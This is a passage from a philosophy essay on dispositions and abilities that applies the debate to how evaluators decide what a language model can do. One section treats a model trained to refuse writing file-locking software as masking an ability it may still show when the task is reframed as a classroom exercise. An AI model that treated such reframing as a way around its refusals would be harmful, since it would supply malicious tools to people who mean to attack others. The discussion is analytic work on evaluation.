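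Counting the falls doesn't help, because there are infinitely many. We can pair each height h below half a metre with the height 0.5 + 3h, which lies between half a metre and two metres. Every height in both ranges then has exactly one partner, so in that sense as many falls leave the cup whole as break it.

Comparisons can change too. Suppose that two cups break in these percentages of falls:

| | On stone | On carpet | Half the falls on stone | 80% of the falls on stone |
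|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 74 |
| Cup B | 60 | 50 | 55 | 58 |

Cup B is more fragile if stone and carpet count equally, but cup A is if stone counts for more. Manley and Wasserman can reply that people have a rough idea of which falls matter, and that someone with a stone kitchen floor should give more weight to stone. This is reasonable and may explain why people sometimes disagree about what is fragile, but nobody has supplied a general rule for the weights. Vetter argues in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that the C-cases must be even more specific than Manley and Wasserman imply, which leaves more of them to weigh. Someone who tests a language model has to make the same sort of choice when selecting prompts.

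### Finks and masks inside the thing

The electro-fink, the packing and the angel are all outside the thing whose disposition is in question. Suppose instead that the sorcerer enchants the glass itself, so that something inside it would make it sturdy as soon as anyone hit it. Choi thinks such a glass is not fragile, and Handfield and Bird agree.

They compare two milk drinkers. Joon is lactose intolerant because his body does not make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk. He sometimes mixes lactase into his drink and then feels fine. He is still lactose intolerant, but the added enzyme masks it. Jim's body makes its own lactase. If a mask could be internal, one could say that Jim is also lactose intolerant and his lactase masks it, which seems absurd.

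Whether a disposition is present also depends on which object we are discussing. The uranium by itself is disposed to melt down, but the whole made up of the uranium, the boron rods and the fail-safe mechanism is not. Handfield and Bird conclude that when something masks a part's disposition, the whole may lack that disposition. They are willing to accept an exception, due to Michael Fara, for temporary masks. A person who gets a stomach ache from lemons may still have that disposition during the hour when a glass of milk protects their stomach, but not after an operation that permanently cures them.

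Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, apply the idea to intelligence, including that of AI systems. They call a system that prevents its own disposition from showing an *autofink*, and argue that autofinks are impossible. If part of the system stops the response, they argue, then the system would not respond, so it never had the disposition. This argument assumes that a disposition implies a "would" statement, which Martin denied. Barack and Jaegle defend the assumption by saying that actual wires do not behave like Martin's, but ordinary wires behind circuit breakers do.

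On the other side, Randolph Clarke imagines a strong man with an internal condition that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Until then he has the same muscles as other strong men, so it is natural to call him strong. Choi replies that the same reasoning would imply that aluminium is disposed to rust, since its structure resembles that of metals that rust and only the oxide film it forms protects it. Choi adds that it would also imply that a healthy bird is disposed to fall out of the sky, and that its power of flight masks this disposition.

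Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, tries to separate the plausible cases from the silly ones. He describes a robot, Batfink, whose battery would electrocute anyone who touched it, except that a device inside the robot disconnects the battery on contact. Tugby takes up a worry of Lauren Ashwell's: if Batfink has no disposition to electrocute people, the device seems to have nothing to do. An opponent can answer that Batfink would *acquire* the disposition if somebody took the device out. But taking it out adds nothing to the robot, and Tugby finds it mysterious that a mere absence could create a new disposition. He proposes that a disposition is present, despite an internal fink, if two conditions hold:

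1. The thing has a part that we would ordinarily think gives it the disposition.
2. Someone could physically remove the fink without adding anything to the thing or otherwise changing it.

Aluminium fails the second condition, because a metal that didn't form the film would be a different substance. The bird meets it, and Tugby accepts that a flying bird is disposed to fall, since it works hard to stay up. But his premise about absences is open to doubt. Lewis deliberately allowed negative properties to be part of a causal basis, because they make a difference to what happens.

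In *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, Kittle (2015) asks instead in what circumstances, and how often, a thing would respond. As a boy, Clarke once broke free in a football game, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. In Kittle's version, he might have been disposed both to score, because he would have scored in 30 per cent of such runs, and to drop the ball, because he would have dropped it in 20 per cent. One boy can have both dispositions, and sometimes one masks the other. A bird cannot both fly and fall in nearly all of the same cases, but it can be disposed to fly in ordinary air and to fall in a vacuum, because those are different circumstances.

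### A model trained to refuse

The language model discussed earlier refuses whenever someone bluntly asks it for a program that locks a stranger's files. If a separate filter reads the model's replies and blocks the program, the case is like the uranium pile. The filter masks a disposition of the model, although the model and filter together do not supply the program. An instruction to refuse in the prompt is also outside the weights. But if the developer trained the model to refuse, the refusals come from the same weights as any programming ability the model has.

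The weights stay fixed while the model replies, so the request does not remove any ability and this is not a fink. Either the refusal is an internal mask over an ability the model still has, or the model lacks the ability.

Choi's side has a good argument that the disposition is absent. The refusal is intrinsic to the weights and lasts as long as they do, so even Fara's exception for temporary masks does not apply. Lewis's definition supports the same conclusion, at least for the disposition to write the program in answer to a blunt request, because the model keeps all its weights and still declines.

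One could reply that only the part of the model that contains the knowledge matters, and that the refusal only interferes with it. Handfield and Bird discuss a similar reply about a pocket calculator, whose processor could perhaps add longer numbers than its display can show. They ask why the processor alone should determine what the calculator is disposed to do. Without the memory, the processor may only be adding one pair of digits at a time. In a language model, whatever produces the refusal may also help to interpret the request, so it may be impossible to separate the knowledge from the interference.

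The word "masked" distinguishes the first model from a second one that never learned to program and was also trained to decline. Both give the same reply to the blunt request, but the first writes programs that encrypt a user's own backups and can explain how file-locking software works, while the second can do neither. Saying only that both lack the ability would leave out this important difference.

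Ashwell's worry is somewhat persuasive here too, since a developer has less reason to train a model to refuse what it could not do anyway. But the training might be a precaution, so by itself it is weak evidence that the model has the ability. Tugby's conditions do not settle the matter. The first model's programming skill may satisfy the first condition, but it is unclear how to apply the second, because changing a weight from 0.31 to 0.28 neither removes nor adds a part. Tugby offers the two conditions only as sufficient, so a model that fails them might still have the ability.

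Kittle's approach seems the most useful. A model that declines nearly every blunt request is not disposed to write the program when asked bluntly. It may still be disposed to write it when the same task is presented as a classroom exercise, and Choi could agree, since he allows such specific dispositions. The two sides would still disagree about the word "masked", but not about what the model would do in either case.

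Refusals alone do not show whether a model has such a disposition, because training can also damage what a model knows. A model that has lost the knowledge might decline in the same words as one that has kept it. Performance on harmless tasks that require the same skills is better evidence.

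## Why "can" does not mean "would if it tried"

A model that always declines a task may still be able to do it, and much the same is true of people. Few people are disposed to dance a samba while reciting the alphabet, but plenty could. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) uses this example to show that abilities differ from dispositions. Some dispositions are also not abilities. Many people are disposed to miss their first deadline, and nobody would call that an ability.

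An ability is a power to act, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the power to speak French as an ability, but not the power to understand it. Speaking is an action, whereas understanding a French sentence usually just happens to anyone who knows the language.

Ability, in the sense that matters here, also requires more than luck. If someone rolls a six with a fair die, she was in one sense able to roll a six, because she did. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls this a simple ability. He contrasts it with an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. She had no such control. Philosophers disagree about how much control is enough.

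### General and specific ability

A tennis player who is miles from any court still has the *general ability* to serve, which she acquired through training. When she is at the service line with a racquet and a ball, she also has the *specific ability* to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. "Can" may also refer to the opportunity alone. A spectator who says that a player could have smashed a lob if he were any good at smashing means that the ball came over at the right height.

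The distinction affects whom we blame. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) describes Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair and watches a child drown. Ben has the general ability to swim but lacks the specific ability, so nobody would blame him for not saving the child.

A general ability can be narrow. In another of Kittle's examples, Ann plans to take her frail father out for coffee and asks her brother whether their father can walk to the car. She is asking about a general ability, but only the ability to walk about fifty metres over flat ground. Her brother would be unhelpful if he said no because their father can't climb steep hills.

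### The conditional analysis

The best-known definition of ability goes back to a remark of David Hume's, which G. E. Moore developed in 1912. In its usual modern form, it is as follows:

S can A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

Moore wrote "chose", but people do many things without first choosing to, and most later versions use "tried". The definition fits many cases. If you tried, you would raise your arm but would not jump over a house. The definition also appealed to philosophers who wanted to reconcile free will with determinism. Even if the past and the laws of nature made it inevitable that you would stay in your chair, it may still be true that you would have stood up if you had tried.

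Like the simple analysis of dispositions, this definition fails in both directions. In *Ifs and Cans*, Austin (1956) describes missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He did try, so on Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts the most similar world in which he tries is our own, where he missed. "He would have holed it if he had tried" is therefore false, although he had the ability.

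One might object that something must have caused Austin to miss, so he could not have holed the putt after all. Austin thinks this objection comes from a modern belief that science can explain everything, whereas the word "can" reflects an older belief that human abilities sometimes fail for no reason. He also insists that he could have holed the putt in exactly the conditions he faced, and that further putts might confirm this.

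A defender of the definition could say that it applies only to specific abilities. The golfer kept his general ability, but at that moment he lacked the specific ability to hole the putt. Vetter and Jaster point out that this reply implies nobody ever fails at anything they were specifically able to do. If you tried to pick up a coin and it slipped, for example, you would count as having been unable to pick it up just then. That seems too strict, since people often blame themselves for a failure because they could have succeeded there and then.

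In 1968, Keith Lehrer gave a counterexample to the other half of the definition, that a person can do something if he would do it if he tried. Someone offers a man a bowl of small red sweets. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he cannot bring himself to touch one. If he had tried to take a sweet, he would have taken it, because he would only have tried if he had been free of the aversion. So the conditional is true, but he is unable to take a sweet. Similarly, a woman in a coma cannot raise her arm, although she would raise it if she tried, since she would have to be awake to try.

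When people ask whether someone can do something, they usually want to know about both physical and psychological obstacles. One could say that the man *can* take a sweet because his arm works and his difficulty is only psychological, but that wouldn't help a host who needs someone to hand round the red sweets.

### Ability as a kind of possibility

Linguists and logicians have usually preferred another definition, on which ability is a restricted kind of possibility:

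S can A if and only if S does A in some possible world that meets condition C.

This is only a template until C is specified. Suppose Jane knows how to ride a bicycle but a thief has taken hers. If C requires only that her body and training stay the same, she rides in some suitable worlds, so she can ride. If C also requires the bicycle to be missing, she rides in none of them, so she can't. Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer held that the conversation determines C, which would explain how "can" expresses both general and specific abilities. The conditional analysis also fits the template, if C admits only the most similar world in which S tries.

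Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that no version of this can be right, because ability does not obey the logic of possibility. Write ◇A for "it is possible that A". Kenny considers two principles:

1. A → ◇A (whatever happens is possible).
2. ◇(A or B) → (◇A or ◇B) (if it is possible that one of two things happens, then at least one of them is possible).

Kenny's counterexample to principle 1 is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. If ◇ expressed ability, this one hit would imply that the player was able to hit the bull. But the hit was a fluke that the player could not repeat.

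A defender of the template has a fairly good technical reply. Principle 1 holds only in systems of logic that always count our own world among the relevant possible worlds, and the weakest standard system, K, doesn't require this. Permission, for example, is a "possibility" that violates the principle, since people do impermissible things. The defender can therefore choose a condition C that our own world sometimes fails to meet.

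However, this blocks only the inference from the actual hit. The defender must also exclude all the other worlds in which a bad player gets lucky. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) describes a small child, Susie, who rarely even hits the dartboard and announces that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Nothing about her body or the room rules out a bullseye, so there are worlds in which she hits it. Excluding those worlds by counting only *normal* ones would also exclude things Susie can do. She speaks English, so she can certainly say "The world is everything that is the case", the opening sentence of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, but a small child saying that would be at least as abnormal as one hitting a bullseye.

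Kenny's case against principle 2 is harder to answer. He has a pack of cards and, presumably, can't see their faces. He can pick a card that is red or black whenever someone asks him to, but he cannot pick a red card on request, or a black one. The template leads to a contradiction:

1. Kenny can pick a card that is red or black.
2. So there is a world meeting condition C in which he picks a card that is red or black.
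3. In that world, the card he picks has one particular colour.
4. If it is red, there is a world meeting C in which he picks a red card, so he can pick a red card. If it is black, he can pick a black card.
5. So he can pick a red card or he can pick a black card, but in fact he can do neither.

The argument works for any C, and retreating to a weaker logic doesn't help, because principle 2 is provable even in K.

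In 1988 Mark Brown replied by using sets of worlds. On this view, S can A if there is a suitable *set* of worlds such that S does A in every world in the set. One can think of each set as containing all the ways that things might turn out if the agent took a certain course:

| Course of action | Possible results | Red or black in every world? | Red in every world? | Black in every world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
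| Pick a card without looking | a red card, a black card | yes | no | no |
| Leave the pack alone | no card | no | no | no |

Kenny can pick a card that is red or black, but he has neither the ability to pick a red one nor the ability to pick a black one. The hopeless darts player also lacks the ability to hit the target, because he misses in most of the possible worlds in which he throws.

Even good players sometimes miss. If the set of worlds for Austin's putt contains even one in which he misses, it follows that he cannot hole the putt, which is the same problem as before. So we have to replace "every world" with something like "enough worlds".

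Mandelkern and colleagues raise a different objection, that Brown's view makes compulsion too weak. "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" means that she is unable *not* to eat one. On Brown's view, this is true if every set contains a world in which she eats another. But then the sentence only means that, whatever she does, she *might* eat another cookie. That is true of most people who have cookies nearby, including people who are not compelled to eat them.

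### Some action that would work

Mandelkern and colleagues return to the conditional, but allow the action the agent tries to be different from the one in question:

S can A if and only if there is some practically available action B such that, if S tried to B, S would A.

They call this the *act conditional analysis*. Suppose a skilled golfer aims to the left of a tree and a freak gust carries the ball off course. If he would have made the shot by aiming to the right, he could have made it, even though he tried and missed. The definition also covers things people do only when they aren't trying to. A healthy person can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if she tried to, she would concentrate on her breathing and breathe oddly. If she tried to write a paper instead, she would breathe normally.

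An action is practically available, roughly, if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing A, or of not doing A. Normally, the agent must know that the action is a way of doing so. Suppose Lizzie is in a rapidly descending plane with a hundred buttons in front of her. One turns on the autopilot and the other ninety-nine ignite the fuel. She can press any button, so there is something she could do that would save the plane. But she doesn't know which button is right, and when the crew asks whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, she should not say "I can". An onlooker who knows the answer could still correctly say, "She can do it, she just has to press the seventh button". Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that "can" has a subjective reading, which depends on what the agent knows, and an objective one, which depends on the facts.

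They require that an agent with a general ability have the specific ability in a suitable proportion of normal situations. If the action is difficult, a low proportion may be enough. For example, it can be true that the basketball player Stephen Curry can make a certain kind of shot even if he misses it half the time.

This account handles Lehrer's sweets plausibly. If the man is so phobic that he could never reasonably decide to take one, then taking one is not practically available to him, so he is unable to do it. The account is less successful with Kenny's cards. On Stalnaker's theory, a "would" statement concerns a single world, so the argument above still applies to a particular draw. Mandelkern and colleagues accept that Kenny either can draw a red card now or can draw a black one now, and suggest that there may be no fact about which of the two he can do.

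Kittle modifies Lehrer's example so that the man doesn't know about his phobia. He thinks it over, reasonably decides to take a sweet, and then finds he can't even try. Taking one was practically available to him, and he would have taken one if he had tried, so the definition wrongly implies that he could have taken one. Mandelkern and colleagues might answer that the decision was not reasonable given all the facts, including the phobia. But then calling an action "reasonable" seems to mean little more than that he is able to try it.

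Kittle thinks this is no accident. On such accounts, trying to take a sweet is just acting, under a description that leaves open whether the person succeeds, rather than a special mental event that comes before the action. So asking whether the man can try is again asking what he can do. Kittle presents this as a dilemma. If practical availability correctly explains what it is to be able to try, it already explains ability, and the conditional is unnecessary. If it doesn't, counterexamples like the sweets will keep arising.

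Mandelkern and colleagues want to explain how people use "can", not to define it without relying on the notion of ability. The example of Lizzie shows something about that use. But someone who is unsure whether a particular person with a phobia can take a sweet will not find out by asking whether taking one is available to him.

Kittle also objects to the appeal to normal situations. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty can do it only while listening to classical music. Both can memorise a pack, but it is hard to say what the normal conditions for doing so would be. In Kittle's view, the speaker's intentions determine which conditions matter, as they did when Ann asked about her father.

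### A disposition to succeed

Michael Fara, in 2008, used dispositions instead of conditionals:

S has the ability to A in circumstances C if and only if S has the disposition to A when, in circumstances C, S tries to A.

A disposition does not have to show itself every time, so a golfer can be disposed to hole short putts when he tries and still miss one. Fara's definition also allows for masks. Being drunk, for example, stops a gymnast from doing a handstand but does not take away her general ability to do one.

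The man with the phobia is more of a problem, since he may well be disposed to take a sweet when he tries. Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to respond to circumstances it cannot be in. A rubber ball nailed to a wall, where nobody can drop it, is no longer disposed to bounce when dropped. In the same way, the man cannot try to take a sweet, so he has no disposition to take one when he tries. Randolph Clarke points out that, by this reasoning, salt in an unbreakable container is not soluble. Hardly anyone would accept that, because the container does not change the salt.

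Kadri Vihvelin, who holds a similar view, suggests that an ability may be a bundle of dispositions, including the disposition to form intentions in response to one's desires and beliefs. The phobic might have only some of the dispositions in the bundle. Vetter and Jaster reply that a phobia or a coma could leave all of these dispositions intact and only prevent anything from triggering them. A disposition can survive when nothing triggers it, but in at least one important sense of "ability", the agent must be able to start the action herself.

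Clarke also has a more general objection. Ben, in his chair, may still have a disposition to swim when he tries. But the ropes would stop him, and he neither put them there nor can do anything about them, so it is not up to him whether he swims. Clarke concludes that Fara has described some kind of capacity, but not the ability that matters for free will. Fara's defenders can reasonably answer that they are describing general ability, which Ben has. But this leaves specific ability unexplained, and that is what a bystander shouting for help is asking about. Vetter (2019), in *Are abilities dispositions?*, concludes that this approach fails as a general account of abilities.

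### Success in enough situations

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, rejects both the simple conditional and the view that ability is a restricted possibility. In a simplified form, Jaster's *success view* of ability is this:

S has the ability to A if and only if S does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to A.

This resembles Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions, with intending to act in place of the stimulus condition. It works well for most of the cases so far. Suppose that 80 per cent is a high enough proportion (the figures here are invented):

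| What the person intends | Success rate | Able to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| A good golfer intends to hole a short putt | 95% | yes |
| A hopeless darts player intends to hit the bull | 0.1% | no |
| Kenny intends to pick a card that is red or black | 100% | yes |
| Kenny intends to pick a red card | 50% | no |
| Kenny intends to pick a black card | 50% | no |

The golfer keeps his ability when he misses, and a lucky throw doesn't give the darts player the ability to hit the target. Kenny's card example doesn't lead to a contradiction either, because a person can succeed at drawing "a red or black card" far more often than at drawing a card of one specified colour.

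If the man with the phobia never intends to take a sweet in any relevant situation, there are no cases from which to calculate a proportion. Jaster also requires the agent to have the intention in some of these situations, so the man lacks the ability. But this works only if he has the phobia in all the relevant situations. Without it, he would sometimes intend to take a sweet and would nearly always succeed. We therefore have to decide what to hold fixed, just as we do with "would" statements. The proportion also depends on how much weight we give each situation, as it did for the falling cups.

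It is also hard to say what proportion is high enough. Suppose a great basketball player makes 40 per cent of his shots from a very difficult position. Most people would say that he can make that shot. Yet Kenny picks a red card 50 per cent of the time when he intends to, and he can't pick one on request. No single threshold gives the right answer about both. Jaster allows the required proportion to vary with the context, so we could set it lower for basketball than for cards, but we would still need to explain why. The likely reason is that a person with no skill would also pick a red card half the time but would almost never make the shot. If that is right, the ability depends partly on how much better the agent does than someone relying on luck, which the success rate alone doesn't measure.

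### Lifts, steel and asteroids

Trying and intending seem to require some sort of mind. Yet people naturally say that things without minds are "able" to do things, even if philosophers often reserve "ability" for agents. Kittle collects examples from science books, including a particle detector that physicists hoped would be able to detect the Higgs boson and a warmer atmosphere that is able to hold more moisture.

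The view that ability is a restricted possibility applies to these things as it stands, because it doesn't refer to a will. But luck is as hard to exclude on this view for a machine as it was for Susie. Brown's sets of worlds handle luck better, but applying them to a thing that chooses nothing requires a substitute for the agent's courses of action.

When the conditional analysis is applied to a ship, someone other than the ship has to do the trying. Moore suggested that "the ship could have gone faster" means that it would have gone faster if her officers had chosen. Austin noticed that this changes the definition considerably, because the "if" clause is now about the officers, and they choose to open the throttle, not to go faster. He thought that people perhaps say "could" of a ship only because a person's free will is obviously involved.

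Mandelkern and colleagues take "This elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds" to mean, roughly, that enough normal people could get it to carry that weight by loading it and pressing the button. They are willing to say that a flower that follows the sun is itself trying to do so. Kittle replies that the flower would then also have to be capable of reasonably deciding to follow the sun, which is absurd. He adds that an asteroid may be able to cause a mass extinction because of its mass, even if nobody could do anything to make it cause one.

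Without the trying, Fara's definition requires only a disposition to do A in certain circumstances. That may be all people mean when they say a lift can carry a certain weight. But a fragile glass would then be "able" to break in the same sense, and the definition would no longer distinguish an ability from a tendency, such as a tendency to miss deadlines.

Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, removes agency from the account. In his view, S is able to A only if some state of S is causally sufficient for A, given suitable background circumstances. The structure of a piece of steel may be sufficient for it to withstand a pressure of 100 tons. An expert darts player's intention to throw is sufficient for hitting the target if nobody pushes her and there is no gust of wind. A beginner's intention isn't sufficient, because the result also depends on chance. This neatly excludes luck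 for both people and things, but it is too strict for the basketball player unless the "suitable background circumstances" include whatever makes the difference between his hits and his misses.

Jaster separates abilities to act from what she calls non-agentive abilities, such as smelling and digesting, and extends the success view to both. Nobody intends to digest, so something other than an intention must determine which situations are relevant, presumably the arrival of food in the stomach. We also need to know what counts as success, which is usually clear for artifacts because people make them for a purpose. A lift succeeds when it carries its load, but a glass doesn't succeed at anything by breaking.

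## A conditional definition of what a model can do

As with lifts, there is usually some agreement about what would count as success for a language model, but it is less obvious what would count as the model trying. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, still think the conditional analysis is a good place to start. They propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They give "trying" a technical meaning that an evaluator can check, and they don't assume that models are agents. The proposal concerns general abilities, such as adding two-digit numbers.

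### What the claim is about

The name "GPT-4" might refer to a set of weights or to the whole product, including its hidden instructions, filters and tools. Harding and Sharadin count only the weights and the fixed procedure for using them as the model. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the *tokenizer* (the software that cuts text into fragments) and the method of choosing the next fragment. They regard this as a largely conventional choice, and it suits the way evaluators vary the surrounding software from test to test. If evaluators kept some piece of software the same in every test, it would make sense to count it as part of the model.

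In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) also think that no choice is right for every purpose, but they insist that evaluators state which one they made. In some safety tests, for instance, a team of people tries to hack a computer system with an AI system's help. The result depends on the team's size, skills and motivation, so it is unclear whether it reflects the AI system or the people.

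An evaluator also has to specify the task by giving a set of *queries* and a condition for success. If the task is to add two-digit numbers, one query is the pair (23, 34), and the model succeeds on it by outputting 57. An evaluator can phrase the same query as different prompts, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "Add 23 to 34", and Harding and Sharadin treat the choice of prompt as a background condition.

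A badly chosen set of queries may measure the wrong thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. In some cases, results agreed more closely between benchmarks with a similar format than between benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. A high score on a multiple-choice test of reasoning might therefore depend a good deal on the format.

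What counts as success depends partly on what people want. *Capabilities* (2024) defines a capability accordingly, as a disposition that somebody has an interest in seeing realised. On this definition, a sociopath's lack of conscience is a capability from the point of view of a drug cartel that needs killers. The definition would also explain why nobody lists "changes its answer when someone rewords the question" among a model's capabilities, although many models have that disposition. But knowing that people want correct proofs does not help anyone find out whether a model can write them.

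### Luck, poor conditions and coincidence

Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks each text fragment at random, with all fragments equally likely. It has some chance of writing any text, including a correct proof about prime numbers. If it picks from 50,000 fragments and the proof is 200 fragments long, the chance of getting exactly that proof is about 1 in 10⁹⁴⁰. Even if UNIFORM produced the proof, nobody should conclude that it can prove things. A definition of ability must therefore require *reliability*, meaning success across a range of queries.

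A single failure is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. The model may fail a question because of ambiguous wording, chance or a fault in the software that reads its answer. For this reason, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar questions.

The definition must also separate *competence*, what a model is able to do, from *performance*, what it does in a given test. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries makes more mistakes in dim light but doesn't lose the ability. Similarly, a better prompt may raise a model's score while its weights stay the same.

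These requirements suggest a simple definition, which Harding and Sharadin think most people in the field assume: a model can do a task if there are *some* background conditions in which it does the task reliably. This is a version of the view that ability is a restricted kind of possibility. They reject the definition because a model may succeed reliably by coincidence. If Kevin has already seen every vase in the test along with its label, a perfect score shows only that he recognises the vases. Or he may be sorting them by how worn they look, and the worn ones in that collection happen to be the forgeries.

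BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of entailment, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found that simple shortcuts explained much of its success, such as answering "yes" when the two sentences share enough words. This shortcut often gives the right answer, but it fails on a pair like "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", which share most of their words even though the second doesn't follow from the first. BERT's performance fell when the researchers tested it on sentences chosen to defeat the shortcuts.

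Memorisation is the other danger. Kıcıman and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could reason about causes and found that it had largely memorised one of the standard sets of test questions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore accepts a high benchmark score as a sign of wider ability only if the model learned the concepts the test was meant to cover and did not train on the test data.

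### The definition and its test

Harding and Sharadin add a conditional to the simple definition in order to exclude coincidences:

A model M can do a task T if and only if, under at least one set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across the queries for T: if the best explanation of M's output is that the output is directed at doing T, then M succeeds at T.

When the "if" part is true, they say for short that the model "tries" to do T. An explanation of this kind is useful only if it helps to predict what the model would have done in other circumstances, so they propose a behavioural test. An output is directed at T if and only if:

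1. M gives a different output when someone changes the prompt in a way that is relevant to T.
2. M gives the same output when someone changes the prompt in a way that is irrelevant to T.

The output does not have to be correct, because a model can try and fail. To find out whether M can do T, an evaluator then follows these steps:

1. Specify the task and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
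3. Turn every query into a prompt and record the output.
4. Apply a test for trying that was fixed in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. Conclude that M can do T if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries that remain. Otherwise conclude that it can't.

Suppose the task is to add two-digit numbers, the query is (23, 34), and the model outputs 57. A relevant change replaces 23 with 24, and an irrelevant one replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". Harding and Sharadin compare a plain question with two prompts that produce the right answer for the wrong reason:

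| Prompt | First output | 24 in place of 23 | "plus" in place of "+" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 57 | 58 | 57 | yes |
| Question, with an order to answer 57 whatever it is | 57 | 57 | 57 | no |
| Question, with an order to give a random number from 50 to 60 | 57 | perhaps 52 | perhaps 59 | no |

The test needs several changes of each kind. If the random numbers are equally likely, the model has a 1 in 11 chance of repeating 57 after the irrelevant change and a 10 in 11 chance of giving a different number after the relevant one. It would pass both parts by luck about 8 per cent of the time. With three irrelevant changes instead of one, that chance falls below 0.1 per cent.

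In an invented example, an evaluator tests a model on 1,000 pairs of numbers under two sets of conditions. When asked the plain question, the model tries to add 980 of the pairs and gets 970 right, or 99 per cent. When the evaluator also asks for the answer in rhyming verse, the model tries 300 and gets 150 right. By the definition, the model can add, because one good set of conditions is enough.

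Under this definition, a prompt can improve a score in two ways. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help get a model to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it does. They also recommend comparing two models under the conditions that suit each best, even if this means giving them different prompts. Identical prompts, which evaluators often use to be fair, may handicap one model if they suit the other.

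*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts several of Harding and Sharadin's distinctions, including the one between a model and its background conditions. It is meant to describe evaluations as people now carry them out, and its main elements do not include a test for whether a model is trying.

### Another task or a failed attempt

Suppose a model answers 782, the product of 23 and 34, when someone asks for 23 + 34. If the evaluator changes 23 to 24, the answer becomes 816, and if she replaces "+" with "plus", it stays at 782. By the two-part test, the model is trying to add and failing. Harding and Sharadin say that a model is not trying to add if multiplication explains its outputs better. Multiplication predicts these outputs exactly, so the test conflicts with their definition. An evaluator can fix this by checking how the output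 changes as well as whether it changes.

A harder case is a model that adds two-digit numbers but never carries, so that 27 + 35 comes out as 52. It is right for the 55 per cent of pairs that need no carrying. "Adding without carrying" predicts all its outputs, including the wrong ones, so it seems to be the best explanation of them, although most people would say that the model tries to add and often fails. If the model is only trying to add without carrying, it never tries to add, and the evaluator would have to discard every result.

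Any systematic mistake is a success at some other task, if we describe that task oddly enough. Harding and Sharadin could reply that the best explanation is not always the one with the most accurate predictions, and that adding without carrying is a strange goal. This reply would be convincing for a schoolchild, because we know what the teacher asked for and roughly what children want. It is less clear what makes a goal strange for a language model.

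### Prompts that supply the answer

Because the definition requires only *some* favourable set of background conditions, an evaluator may search through as many prompts as she likes. Harding and Sharadin recognise that a prompt might contain the answer. To exclude such prompts, they rely on the test for whether the model is trying to do the task. This works when the prompt orders the model to say 57.

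The test works less well when the prompt contains a table with the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. A model that looks up 23 and 34 in the table will answer 57, answer 58 if the question changes to 24 + 34, and ignore irrelevant rewording. It passes the test, but the evaluator did the adding when she made the table. She could expose this by putting some false sums in it. If the model then answers 61 to 23 + 34 because the table lists 61, it was reading the sum from the table rather than adding.

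*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses this idea to find out why models that take images as well as text fail at a task. It compares a model's performance when the prompt supplies no results for the earlier steps, when it supplies correct ones, and when it supplies false ones. For example, a model might have to add up the prices on a photographed receipt. If it usually fails with the photograph alone but succeeds once somebody types in the prices, its difficulty was reading the receipt. It is then fair to say that the model can add the prices, as long as we mention that it had help reading them.

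Tools raise the same problem. A calculator is not part of the weights, so for Harding and Sharadin it is a background condition. A model that can only copy numbers into a calculator therefore counts as able to multiply ten-digit numbers, because it succeeds reliably in some set of background conditions, namely those with a calculator. People do say that a clerk with a calculator can multiply such numbers, but not usually when the question is about the clerk's arithmetic. The simplest remedy is to name the conditions in the claim, as in "these weights can multiply ten-digit numbers with a calculator". Harding and Sharadin allow for such claims when they discuss what a model can do in the setting where people will use it. There the evaluator holds fixed whatever the users cannot change and varies the rest.

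The word "some" also makes it difficult to show that a model lacks an ability. Under the definition, a model lacks an ability only if it fails under *every* set of conditions, and an evaluator tries only several. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly says that it is particularly hard to be sure a capability is absent, because success depends so much on the examples and on how people ask.

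### Discarded outputs

An evaluator testing whether UNIFORM can add discards all its outputs, because none is directed at addition. If the "if" in the definition is a material conditional, the conditional is then true for every query, so the definition wrongly implies that UNIFORM can add and, by the same argument, do everything else. Carnap's match likewise counted as soluble because it never went into water. A "would" conditional doesn't obviously help. UNIFORM ignores its prompt by design, so it could not try to add and still be UNIFORM, and on Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts a "would" conditional is true whenever its "if" part is impossible.

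Harding and Sharadin plainly don't intend this result. They say the evidence is better the more queries a model tries, and that evaluators should be wary if it tries only a narrow range. The definition would be safer if it required a minimum number of attempts, just as Jaster requires that a person have the intention in some of the relevant situations.

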